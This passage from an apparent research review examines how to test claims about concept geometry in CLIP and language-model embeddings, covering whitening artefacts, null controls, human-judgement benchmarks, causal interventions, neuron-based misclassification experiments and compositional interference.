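Some patterns appear without any search because the processing creates them. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues tested a prize-winning claim about how language models arrange categories. The claim was that the vector for a broad concept such as "animal" is at right angles to the difference between the "mammal" and "animal" vectors, and that the vectors of sibling categories form the corners of a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional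 counterpart).

Golechha and colleagues repeated the analysis with emotions, with five nonsense categories of about a hundred unrelated things each, and with random vectors that did not come from a trained model. The same patterns appeared each time. They attribute this to whitening, which the original analysis applied to all word vectors first. Whitening pushes vectors towards right angles with each other, and with a small vocabulary it can make all pairs equally similar, so cosine similarity can't rank them. For example, if a researcher centres and whitens 400 linearly independent word vectors in a 512-dimensional space, leaving out the directions in which they do not vary, every pair of different words has a cosine of exactly -1/399.

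Right angles between a category and its subtypes then follow from arithmetic. Suppose that whitening has made the vectors for "violin", "Tuesday", "gravel" and "soup" orthonormal. Let $p$, the vector of a made-up category, be the average of all four, and let $s$, the vector of a made-up subtype, be the average of "violin" and "Tuesday". Then

$$p\cdot s=2\cdot\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac14,\qquad p\cdot p=4\cdot\tfrac1{16}=\tfrac14,\qquad p\cdot(s-p)=0.$$

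The calculation uses only the fact that the subtype's words also belong to the category. What the words mean makes no difference.

Kiho Park, one of the researchers behind the original claim, replied with a revised paper that contains better controls. They tested the right angles in Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google:

- Replacing the true broader category with a random one moved the cosine far away from 0. High dimension alone therefore does not explain the right angles.
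- Shuffling the vectors among the words left the right angles in place, as the arithmetic predicts, because shuffled subtypes still share their words with the category.
- Estimating each concept from its own random 70 per cent of words breaks this overlap. The cosines for shuffled vectors then moved to around -0.2, while those for the real vectors stayed near 0.

In the last test, the same arithmetic gives -0.24 for a subtype with half of its category's words. The shuffled vectors therefore behaved roughly as meaningless categories should, unlike the real ones. Park also objected that the plot for emotions had never included an estimated vector for "joy". When one was included, "sadness" had a cosine of 0.68 with the difference between "sadness" and "joy", far from the 0 of a right angle.

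The reply makes a good case that meaning contributes to the right angles in Gemma-2B. The simplices are still uninformative on their own, because any four points that do not lie in one plane form a tetrahedron.

### A test for structure in CLIP's image embeddings

In work that appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, Zhao et al. test whether CLIP's image embeddings have preferred directions at all. Their null hypothesis is that the cloud of embeddings has the same distribution after any rotation. The test works as follows:

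1. Put the embeddings into a matrix with one row per image, scale it, and compute its singular value decomposition, $UDV^\top$. Keep the first few columns of $U$ except the very first, which mostly reflects the mean. The columns of $U$ all have the same size, so directions with a large spread cannot dominate.
2. Compute a statistic from the remaining $k$ columns.
3. Turn every row by its own random rotation. Each row keeps its length, but any direction that the images had in common is gone. Compute the statistic again.
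4. Repeat step 3 many times. The p-value is the share of rotated copies that score at least as high as the original.

Zhao et al. use two statistics. One is the average absolute excess kurtosis of the columns, which measures how far their values depart from a bell curve. For a normal distribution it is 0. For a column that is 1 for one image in a hundred and 0 for the rest, it is about 95. The other is the highest value that a rotation $R$ can give to the Varimax function,

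$$v(U,R)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left([UR]_{i\ell}^4-\Big(\frac1n\sum_{q=1}^{n}[UR]_{q\ell}^2\Big)^2\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of images. The fourth powers reward rows with a few large entries. A row (1, 0) contributes 1 to their sum, but turned by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71), it contributes only 0.5. A high maximum means that there are axes along which most images have values near zero and a few have large ones.

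For photographs from ImageNet, kurtosis and Varimax were both far outside the range of the rotated copies. Neither differed significantly from the rotated copies for 10,000 images of white noise (p = 0.62 for kurtosis and 0.81 for Varimax) or for purely random vectors (p = 0.55 and 0.60).

However, the null hypothesis is easy to reject. Any clustering of the images would be enough, including a split between close-ups and landscapes. The result also applies to the collection as a whole, not to a particular direction, and it isn't evidence about lists of words. It also doesn't show that CLIP's own 512 coordinates have meanings, because the Varimax maximum is taken over all rotations and so doesn't change when the whole cloud is rotated.

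The best rotation can also be used to split embeddings into concepts. The columns of $VR$ are the concepts, which are orthogonal, and the rows of $UDR$ contain each image's weights. Zhao et al. name a concept after the text descriptions with the largest components along it. They compare two of these concepts with unrotated singular vectors. One, which they selected by hand, is about butterflies feeding on flowers. The other, which they drew at random from 50, has descriptions that mention drumsticks, bassoon reeds, pencils and screwdrivers, which seem to share a long, thin shape more than a meaning.

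Zhao et al. prove that Varimax finds the correct axes if the concepts' weights are independent of each other. Concepts that often appear together, such as dogs and leashes, violate this assumption, and they are among the relations a search is supposed to find. Zhao et al. also prove a lower bound on the error of methods with a fixed vocabulary, such as SpLiCE. But that bound is zero whenever the word vectors span the whole space, as 15,000 words in 512 dimensions almost certainly do.

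Removing background concepts raised accuracy on the Waterbirds pictures from 84.8 to 89.6 per cent, and from 38.1 to 60.7 per cent on the hardest group. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the hardest group gained only 0.9 points, and 0.7 of that came from rebuilding the embeddings without removing anything. Unlike the experiment by Gentile and colleagues, this one had no control that removed the same number of directions at random.

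### What a control keeps and what it destroys

A useful control removes the relation being tested and changes as little else as possible. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), for example, tests a method that finds a word's broader category with an accuracy of 0.74 to 0.84 in four language models. When the researchers reassigned the correct answers among words of the same kind, accuracy fell to between 0.007 and 0.018. The set of answers stayed the same, so the method cannot have succeeded merely by favouring common answers.

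How widely the vectors are shuffled also affects what a control tests. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) shuffles vectors across the whole vocabulary in one control and only within each small hierarchy in another. The narrower shuffle keeps all the similarities within a hierarchy, so it tests whether each word is in the right place, not just whether the words belong together.

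For lists of neighbours, the main options are:

| Control | Keeps | Destroys | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the words among the vectors | All vectors and cosines | Which word has which vector | How often do people see a theme in random words? |
| Pair each list with another query | The lists and their themes | The link to the query | Does the theme concern this query? |
| Draw random vectors with the same mean and covariance | The shared mean and uneven spread | Clusters of related words | How high do scores get by chance? |
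| Rotate all vectors together | Every cosine | The role of single coordinates | Does the method depend on the axes? |
| Retrain on shuffled text | Word frequencies and training method | Which words occur together | Is frequency enough to explain the result? |

Shuffling the words works only with an outside judge. The method's own scores stay exactly the same, because the vectors have not changed.

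Random vectors with a matching mean and covariance avoid this problem, but they are also a weak test. *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (Quigley, 2026) uses them as the main control for word2vec and GloVe, another older set of word vectors. The estimated number of dimensions around each word was 26 to 27 for the real vectors and 61 to 71 for the random ones. Retraining on shuffled text left at most 13 per cent of this gap, so the gap depends mostly on which words occur together.

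Quigley also measured how much the neighbour lists of adjacent words overlap, and found more overlap for the real vectors than for the random ones. But skip-gram, one of the training methods, produced 91 per cent of this excess even when trained on shuffled text, because a few words became hubs. The model trained on ordinary text had few hubs, so the source of its excess is unclear. More overlap than random vectors show therefore does not prove that a pattern comes from meaning. Results also varied with the sample of words. Two samples from the same embedding differed by three standard deviations of the control, so Quigley treats differences of less than about seven standard deviations as provisional.

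### CLIP's neighbours and human judgement

Human ratings are the obvious outside check, but people don't fully agree with each other. *Rethinking Word Similarity* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.68 between the ratings of two people who scored the 3,000 word pairs in the MEN collection for relatedness. The average of their ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with the published scores, which come from 50 people. A method whose scores have a correlation of 0.7 with human ratings may therefore do about as well as a single person.

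CLIP's text embeddings reach that level only on the easiest collection, RG-65. Wolfe and Caliskan also tested pairs of verbs (SimVerb-3500) and the vectors that the text encoder computes for individual words on the way to the final embedding:

| Word pairs | Top-layer vector behind the text embedding | Word vectors, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| RG-65 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| WordSim-353 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
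| SimVerb-3500 | 0.13 | 0.30 |

Picking the best layer after seeing the results slightly inflates the figures in the last column. The text encoder still seems to contain information about similar words that the cosines between its final embeddings do not reflect. A poor list of neighbours can therefore result from how the embeddings are compared rather than from the encoder itself.

In *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025), people judged which descriptions and which images were more similar to each other. Cosines between CLIP's text embeddings matched their judgements of the descriptions in 64.8 per cent of cases. Two text-only encoders, SBERT and OpenAI's Ada, reached 66.1 and 83.6 per cent. For images, a fine-tuned CLIP reached 71.1 per cent.

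Other comparisons also favour text-only models for words. Bavaresco and Fernández (2025) found that language-only models matched people's brain responses and their ratings of sensory and other experience better than models trained on text with images or audio. *Robin, a Type of Cat* (Chen, 2025) compared five CLIP-style text encoders and similar models with seven text-only ones on pairs such as robin and bird. The text-only models were generally better, but the CLIP-style ones were better at telling such pairs from pairs on the same level, such as robin and another kind of bird. CLIP does better when the query is a picture. According to Boleda, it came closest of three models to the names people give to drawings and photographs.

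All these studies score pairs, categories or names. None appears to use human judgements to evaluate CLIP's neighbour lists after orthogonalisation or in random subspaces, so it is an open question whether these methods improve on a mean-centred ranking.

Word-association norms would be suitable material for such a test. They are collected by showing people a cue word and recording the words that come to mind. The English Small World of Words data cover more than 12,000 cues, and *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (2026) adds a German collection. Associations include synonyms, categories and things that typically occur together, so they suit a general search for related concepts better than a search for one type of relation. *Which Model Mimics Human Mental Lexicon Better?* compares older word vectors with prompted language models on five association tasks. Neither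 approach was human-like on all five, so the results do not establish which kind of model is best.

### A protocol for comparing a method with mean-centred cosine

A fair test of a new neighbour method could go as follows. The numbers are examples.

1. Fix the encoder, the template and a vocabulary of 5,000 nouns that occur in the association norms. Remove near-duplicates, for instance by keeping only one of any two words with a cosine above 0.9.
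2. Draw 120 queries at random from the cue words. Use 20 for tuning and keep 100 for the test.
3. Choose every setting on the tuning queries, including the dimension of the subspaces, the number of draws or removals and the length of the lists. Write the settings down before running the test.
4. For each test query, make one list of ten words with the new method, one with the mean-centred cosine and one with the whitened cosine. If the new method skips near-synonyms, apply the same filter to the other two, because the filter alone can bring up less obvious words.
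5. Add two control lists, one with shuffled words and one that belongs to a different query.
6. Count how many words on each list people gave as associations to the query. Alternatively, show raters the query with one word at a time, in random order and without the name of the method, and ask whether the two are related.
7. For each query, subtract the centred list's count from the new method's count, then average the differences. Publish all the lists, not a selection.

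If the per-query differences have a standard deviation of two words, their average over 100 queries has a standard error of 0.2 words. An average advantage of 0.1 words could then easily arise by chance, but one of 0.6 words would be unlikely to. To get a p-value, a program can repeatedly flip the sign of each query's difference at random and count how often the average is at least as large as the observed one.

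Tuning on the test queries makes chance matches more likely to pass as significant. If a researcher tries 20 useless settings and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5 per cent level is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64 per cent. In practice, different settings give similar lists, so the tests are not independent and the risk is lower, but still well above 5 per cent.

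Some researchers want to know which individual pairs are related, not just which method is better on average. One option is to use a percentile, which shows how a pair's score compares with others. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) rates the link between a caption and a collection of face photographs by the share of the 10,000 most frequent English words that CLIP links less strongly to the photographs. This helps when all the cosines are high, but it doesn't show whether anything is related, because ten of the 10,000 words are always in the top 0.1 per cent.

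The control with random vectors lets the researcher estimate how many matches are false. Comparing 100 queries with 5,000 words gives 500,000 pairs. Suppose the researcher sets a score threshold that only one in 1,000 random pairs exceeds, and reports every pair above it. Even if no word is related to any query, about 500 pairs will pass, or five per query. If the real embeddings yield 1,200 pairs, roughly 500 of them, or 42 per cent, could be due to chance.

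Examining 200 random subspaces separately raises the number of scores to 100 million and the expected number of false finds to 100,000, although many of these will be repeats of the same pair. Combining the subspaces into one score per pair before applying the threshold brings the expected number of false finds back to 500. Keeping it below one for the whole test requires a threshold that fewer than one in 500,000 random pairs pass, and estimating such a threshold takes several million random scores. The centred cosine needs its own threshold, estimated from the same random vectors. If the centred cosine also yields 1,200 pairs, the new method has not found more related words, though it may have found different ones.

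## What a list of neighbours says about the model

A neighbour that passes every control test is still only a fact about vectors. Bhalla and colleagues, for example, found "lilac flowers" among the main concepts for photographs of monarch butterflies. Someone might draw three different conclusions from this, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | In the example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
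| Encoded | The embeddings of monarch photographs contain information about purple flowers | A ranking or classifier that finds the relation in the vectors and does better than on random ones |
| Used | CLIP is more likely to choose the label "monarch butterfly" if the photograph shows purple flowers | A change to the flowers, or to their part of the vector, that affects the label more than a random change does |
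| Learned from a given source | CLIP picked up the link from training photographs of monarchs on purple flowers | A second model, trained without those photographs, that lacks the link |

A list of neighbours supports at most the claim that the model encodes a relation. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) makes the same point about probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's vectors. An accurate probe shows that the property can be extracted, but not that the model uses it.

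Even an untrained network can encode a lot about what an image shows. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) trained probes on the embeddings of scenes with two objects. The probes identified single properties with 76 per cent accuracy and whole objects (combinations of properties) with 71 per cent when the image encoder had random weights. They reached 94 and 96 per cent with CLIP's trained image encoder.

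### The argument from the training objective

CLIP's training loss and its standard uses depend on cosines between images and texts. *IsoCLIP* shows that images and texts interact in the loss through a single matrix, and that the only term linking images to images compares each image with itself. Neither training nor classification computes the similarity of two words inside a subspace, so a relation that appears only after a projection may have no effect on what CLIP does.

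Classification shows how much of a vector can be irrelevant. Given an image vector $x$ and two class names with vectors $a$ and $b$, CLIP chooses the first if

$$x\cdot(a-b)>0.$$

Any part of $x$ at right angles to $a-b$ has no effect on the choice between $a$ and $b$. With ten classes, the differences between class vectors span at most nine dimensions, so at least 503 of the 512 dimensions of an image embedding have no influence on the label. Similarly, in image search, if all images have the same component along some direction, a word's component along it adds the same amount to every image's score. Two words could therefore be close neighbours because they share a large component along that direction, even though it has no effect on how images are ranked.

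This argument has limits. Which directions matter depends on the task, and the differences between the embeddings of ImageNet's thousand class names can span the whole space. A component that two vectors share in a subspace also contributes to their full cosine, even if it contributes too little to change a ranking of words. Training can be sensitive to such small contributions because a low temperature turns small differences in cosine into large differences in probability.

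The main reply is that other systems use CLIP's vectors without relying on cosines. According to *Multimodal Language Models See Better When They Look Shallower* (2025), LLaVA and Qwen-VL, which answer questions about pictures, use a CLIP model as their vision encoder. The trained layers in these systems can amplify a direction that hardly affects a cosine. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (2024) argues that such systems perceive more than CLIP does with the same encoder. But LLaVA reads vectors for separate patches of the image from an earlier layer, so its abilities are not direct evidence about the final embedding. Oldfield and colleagues' experiment provides more direct evidence. When they projected nouns or adjectives out of CLIP's text embeddings, an image generator produced different pictures.

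### Colours and shapes: encoded but hardly used

The clearest example of information that CLIP encodes but hardly uses is which colour belongs to which object. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested this on CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes. CLIP had to choose between a correct caption, such as "red cube and blue sphere", and the same caption with the colours swapped. It chose correctly for 58 per cent of the test images, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing.

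Probes did far better on the same embeddings. They identified the colour of a particular object, out of eight possible colours, for 96 per cent of images and 100 per cent of captions, using pairings of colour and object that they had not seen in training. As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to recognise all the colours and objects without linking them. Probes on those encoders still reached 66 per cent for images and 85 per cent for text, so a text score that high is not enough to show that an encoder links colours to objects.

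They then learned a single matrix $A$ and replaced each text vector $t$ by $At$ before comparing it with the images, leaving CLIP itself unchanged. Accuracy at choosing between captions rose to 95 per cent. Both embeddings therefore already contained the information, and multiplying by one matrix made it usable. The result also weakens the argument by Kang and colleagues that a space cannot represent both content and pairings, since the method still compares one image vector with one text vector. The gain was smaller on photographs. Accuracy rose from 63 to 69 per cent when captions differed in which object had which attribute, and the matrix slightly lowered accuracy at classifying single objects.

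### Testing use with an intervention

To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers change the information and observe the output. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes four checks:

1. The model's vectors contain the information.
2. The model does worse after the researchers remove it.
3. The drop is larger than when they remove the same amount of random information.
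4. Adding the information back brings performance close to the original level.

Removing information tests whether the model depends on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) contrasts this with activation patching, in which researchers copy part of one input's vector into another's. If the output changes accordingly, the copied part is sufficient to produce the behaviour.

For the last step of CLIP's classification, algebra gives the effect of a removal. Let $c$ be the vector for "lilac flowers", scaled to length 1. Removing it from the image vector $x$ changes the difference between the scores of classes $a$ and $b$ by

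$$-(x\cdot c)\,\big(c\cdot a-c\cdot b\big).$$

The change is zero if both class names are equally close to "lilac flowers", so the phrase could be a near neighbour of "monarch butterfly" without affecting the choice between monarchs and another butterfly. Suppose instead that $x\cdot c=0.20$ and that the class names have cosines of 0.65 and 0.60 with $c$. The difference between the scores then falls by 0.01, which at a temperature of 0.01 divides the odds in favour of "monarch" by about 2.7.

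This calculation removes the direction of the vector for "lilac flowers", which probably also reflects gardens and the colour purple, and removing it can affect other concepts. One could avoid these problems by photographing the same butterfly on purple flowers and on green leaves and comparing the scores.

An intervention can also fail to test whether a model uses the information it encodes, depending on what the researchers measure afterwards. Uselis and colleagues estimated a vector for each object by averaging the embeddings of scenes that contain it. When they subtracted the vectors of both objects in a scene from its embedding, accuracy at identifying the objects fell from 96 to 1 per cent. Subtracting the vectors of absent objects left it at 92 per cent. These results show where CLIP encodes the objects, but not whether it uses that information, because the researchers measured accuracy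 with newly trained probes rather than with CLIP's own matching of images and captions.

Zaigrajew and colleagues changed the weights of single concepts in the embeddings of celebrity portraits and observed the output of a gender classifier built on CLIP. The concept "bearded" was clearly associated with the prediction "male", "glasses" was moderately associated with it, and "blondes" shifted the prediction towards "female". They demonstrated this on a few example portraits. The Waterbirds experiment by Gentile and colleagues is stronger evidence that a model uses a concept, because it measured accuracy over a whole test set and included random directions as a control.

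### Neurons that link several concepts

Relations inside CLIP can also predict its mistakes. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, studied the neurons of the ViT-B/32 image encoder. A neuron is a single unit that computes a number and passes it on to later layers. Its direct contribution to the final embedding is negligible, so they traced the part that flows through the later attention heads, which they call the second-order effect. For neuron $n$ and image $I$, this effect is approximately

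$$\phi_n(I)\approx x_n(I)\,r_n+b_n,$$

where $r_n$ is a fixed direction in the space shared by images and texts, $x_n(I)$ is its strength for the image and $b_n$ is an average. Replacing the second-order effects of all neurons in layer 9 by their averages lowered accuracy on ImageNet to 29.6 per cent, so CLIP does use them. Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2 per cent of images.

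Since $r_n$ lies in the shared space, Gandelsman and colleagues could write it as a weighted sum of a few word vectors. Many neurons combined several concepts. The words for one neuron included "yacht", "motorhome" and "cabriolet". Ships and cars are both vehicles, so Gandelsman and colleagues exaggerate when they call them unrelated. Longer descriptions linked the same neuron to stretch limousines and pinstriped suits, which are a better example of unrelated concepts.

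They used these links to produce images that CLIP misclassifies:

1. Take two classes, such as dog and deer, and subtract the vector of the correct class name from that of the wrong one. Call the difference $v$.
2. Find the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions $r_n$ have the largest dot products with $v$, ignoring the sign.
3. Add up each word's weights over these neurons, multiplying each weight by $v\cdot r_n$. Keep the 25 words with the highest totals, leaving out synonyms of the wrong class.
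4. Have a language model write scenes that combine the correct class with some of these words, and have an image generator draw 100 pictures.
5. Remove pictures that show the wrong class or lack the correct one, and let CLIP choose between the two names.

The table shows how many of the 100 pictures CLIP misclassified, averaged over three runs. For comparison, Gandelsman and colleagues took words from random neurons and words whose text embeddings were most similar to $v$.

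| Classes | Words from random neurons | Words most similar to $v$ | Words from selected neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, deer | 0.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| bird, frog | 0.3 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| ship, truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| ship, automobile | 1.3 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

The words most similar to $v$ are an ordinary list of neighbours, so the experiment also tests how well such a list predicts errors. On average, these words led to 2.4 misclassified pictures per hundred, compared with 10.9 for the words from selected neurons. The difference for bird and frog is within the variation between runs, but the differences for the other three pairs are clear. Relations that affect CLIP's output can therefore be missing from the top of a cosine ranking. These relations are fairly weak, since CLIP still classified at least three quarters of the pictures correctly for every pair.

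Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) offer a general explanation for such errors. A network that represents more features than it has dimensions cannot place them all at right angles, so the features interfere. They show that the pattern of successful attacks can be predicted from how the features are arranged.

### Adversarial Concept Search

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, use the same idea to predict which combinations of concepts a language model will get wrong. They presented the work in a November 2026 post on the Kempner Institute's blog. Their hypothesis is that a model has difficulty keeping two concepts apart if their vectors are close. For a set $S$ of concept vectors $a_i$, they define the compositional interference as

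$$\mathrm{CI}=\max_{i\in S}\ \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S,\,j\ne i}|\cos(a_i,a_j)|.$$

For two vectors this is just half the absolute value of their cosine.

One test used two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. Lu and colleagues took one vector from the model while it processed "author of *1984*" and another while it processed "birth year of George Orwell". They kept only questions whose two parts the model could answer separately. They ranked the combined questions by interference, without running the model on them, and checked whether the questions it failed came first. They scored the ranking by average precision, which equals the failure rate for a random order.

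Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, failed on 78.4 per cent of the combined questions, so a random ranking would score 0.784. The ranking by interference scored 0.873. In a second test, the model had to recall facts in ten languages, and the interference was between a fact's English vector and a subspace for the target language. The score was higher than the failure rate in every language, with margins from 0.059 for Korean to 0.200 for Dutch. With two other models, it was higher in 19 of 20 cases. The exception was Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B, possibly because that model stores some facts directly in Chinese.

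Interference only weakly predicts whether the model will answer a single question correctly. The correlation was -0.21, about 4 per cent of the variance, and it depended on mean-centring within groups of similar prompts. Without centring, the correlation was +0.18 and the score fell to 0.778, slightly worse than random. Using raw cosines would therefore have led to the opposite conclusion about which questions are difficult.

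The study gives good reason to think that distances between concept vectors can contain information about behaviour. But it does not include an intervention, so something else could cause both the closeness and the errors. Its vectors also come from the middle layers of language models, and later layers process them further, whereas CLIP's final embeddings are compared directly by cosine similarity. It remains to be tested whether CLIP confuses close neighbours when they appear together.

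### Tracing a relation to the training data

Evidence about where a relation comes from is usually indirect. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* examines occupation words that CLIP stereotypes by gender. In LAION-400M, the collection used to train an open version of CLIP, captions containing these words and a gendered pronoun were stereotyped too. The paper presents this as one way CLIP may have learned its biases. The count covers only words with a strong stereotype, so it can't be used to tell whether captions are more balanced for other words.

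Search results alone are even less informative about the source. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) cites an earlier test in which about 6.4 of the top ten CLIP results for gender-neutral queries were pictures of men. That number depends partly on how many pictures of men the searched collection contains.

Lu and colleagues examined the role of the data more directly by training small models on artificial commands such as "jump twice". In 11 of 13 settings, interference correlated more strongly with errors than either the frequency of the concepts or their co-occurrence did. They also trained many models on identical data with different random seeds, and kept 75 that made enough errors to test. For each model, they ranked all 75 models' vectors from worst to best by how well they predicted that model's errors. If the data determined everything relevant, a model's own vectors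 would have an average rank of 38. The actual average was 42.1, a small but statistically significant advantage (p = 0.008). Part of the useful geometry therefore comes from chance events in training, which counting words in captions cannot explain.

### Textual and visual neighbourhoods

A relation between two words may not hold between pictures of the things they name. Naber, Frassinelli and Schulte im Walde (2025), in *Evaluating Textual and Visual Semantic Neighborhoods of Abstract and Concrete Concepts*, compared neighbour lists for 1,500 nouns, drawing the neighbours from a vocabulary of 5,448 nouns. A third of the 1,500 were abstract, such as "idea", a third were concrete, such as "apple", and the rest were in between. They took text vectors from seven models. For the image vectors, they ran up to 35 pictures per noun from a web search through four image encoders, including CLIP's,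 and averaged the results.

They measured the share of the top 25 neighbours that two models have in common and corrected it for chance:

$$\text{score}=\frac{O-O_{\text{rand}}}{1-O_{\text{rand}}},$$

where $O$ is the observed share and $O_{\text{rand}}$ is the share expected from random lists, here about 0.005. The table gives the score for the best-matching pair of models in each group.

| Pair of models | Abstract nouns | In between | Concrete nouns |
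|---|---|---|---|
| Text and text | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Image and image | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Text and image | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

The best pair of a text model and an image model shared only six or seven of 25 neighbours for concrete nouns, and three or four for abstract nouns. Agreement was generally higher for longer lists, which suggests that the models agree more on the broad area around a concept than on its closest neighbours. Using more pictures per noun also increased agreement, with little further gain beyond 20 to 25 pictures.

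A neighbour found with one kind of data is therefore weak evidence of a general fact about the concept. The study did not use CLIP's text encoder, however, and CLIP's training should make its two encoders agree more than separate models do. Koishigarina and colleagues compared the directions that their probes learned for object colours in images and in captions. The cosine between the two sets was only 0.20 on CLEVR and 0.09 on pictures of animals with varying attributes, which suggests that the encoders' agreement does not extend to every relation. A direction found by comparing words may have a different meaning, or none, for images.

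Pictures also contain more than the concept being studied, so a single photograph is an ambiguous query. In Herzog and Wang's cat-and-dog test, CLIP classified 84.2 per cent of photographs correctly when it had one example of each animal to compare them with, and 99.7 per cent when it had 16 of each. The embeddings already contained the difference between cats and dogs, but one example of each was not enough to identify it reliably. To check a relation between two words, it is therefore better to compare averages over many photographs of each thing than to look up the neighbours of a single picture.

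### Wording, vocabulary and word sense

The wording of a query matters more after a concept has been projected out. Suppose two templates give embeddings for "coffee" that are 0.2 apart, which for vectors of length 1 means a cosine of 0.98. Their neighbour lists will be nearly the same. If we remove a concept that has a cosine of 0.85 with both embeddings, and the difference between them is orthogonal to that concept, the difference keeps its length while the embeddings get shorter. After rescaling, the cosine between them is only 0.93. It would be 0.79 if the removed concept had a cosine of 0.95 with both. A neighbour that appears with only one template may reflect the phrasing, so it makes sense to repeat the search with several templates and keep the words that most of the lists share.

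The choice of vocabulary can change the apparent meaning of a direction even when the model and the direction stay fixed. Gandelsman and colleagues described each neuron twice, once with common English words and once with image descriptions written by ChatGPT. These are among the leading texts for three neurons:

| Common words | Image descriptions |
|---|---|
| snowy, frost, closings, advent | falling snowflakes, a person in extreme weather, a holiday service |
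| woodworking, cedar, heirloom | a wooden sled, a wooden cutting board, beach accessories |
| refreshments, gelatin, sour, cosmopolitan | a lime garnish, candies in glass containers, a melting popsicle |

The lists overlap in theme, but someone who saw only "closings" and "advent" would not think of a snowstorm. The descriptions reproduced the neurons' effect on classification better than single words did when there were few texts per neuron, but the two vocabularies did equally well with 128. Neither list can therefore be considered the definitive list of concepts that a neuron represents.

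A word with several senses can have neighbours that relate to only one of them. The neighbours of "crane" could include both "heron" and "excavator", and each relation may be real, but only one applies to any given photograph. Adding the sense to the query, as in "a photo of a crane, a type of bird", helps if the researcher already knows the word is ambiguous. Otherwise, averaging the embeddings of photographs separately for each sense can show which neighbours belong to which sense.
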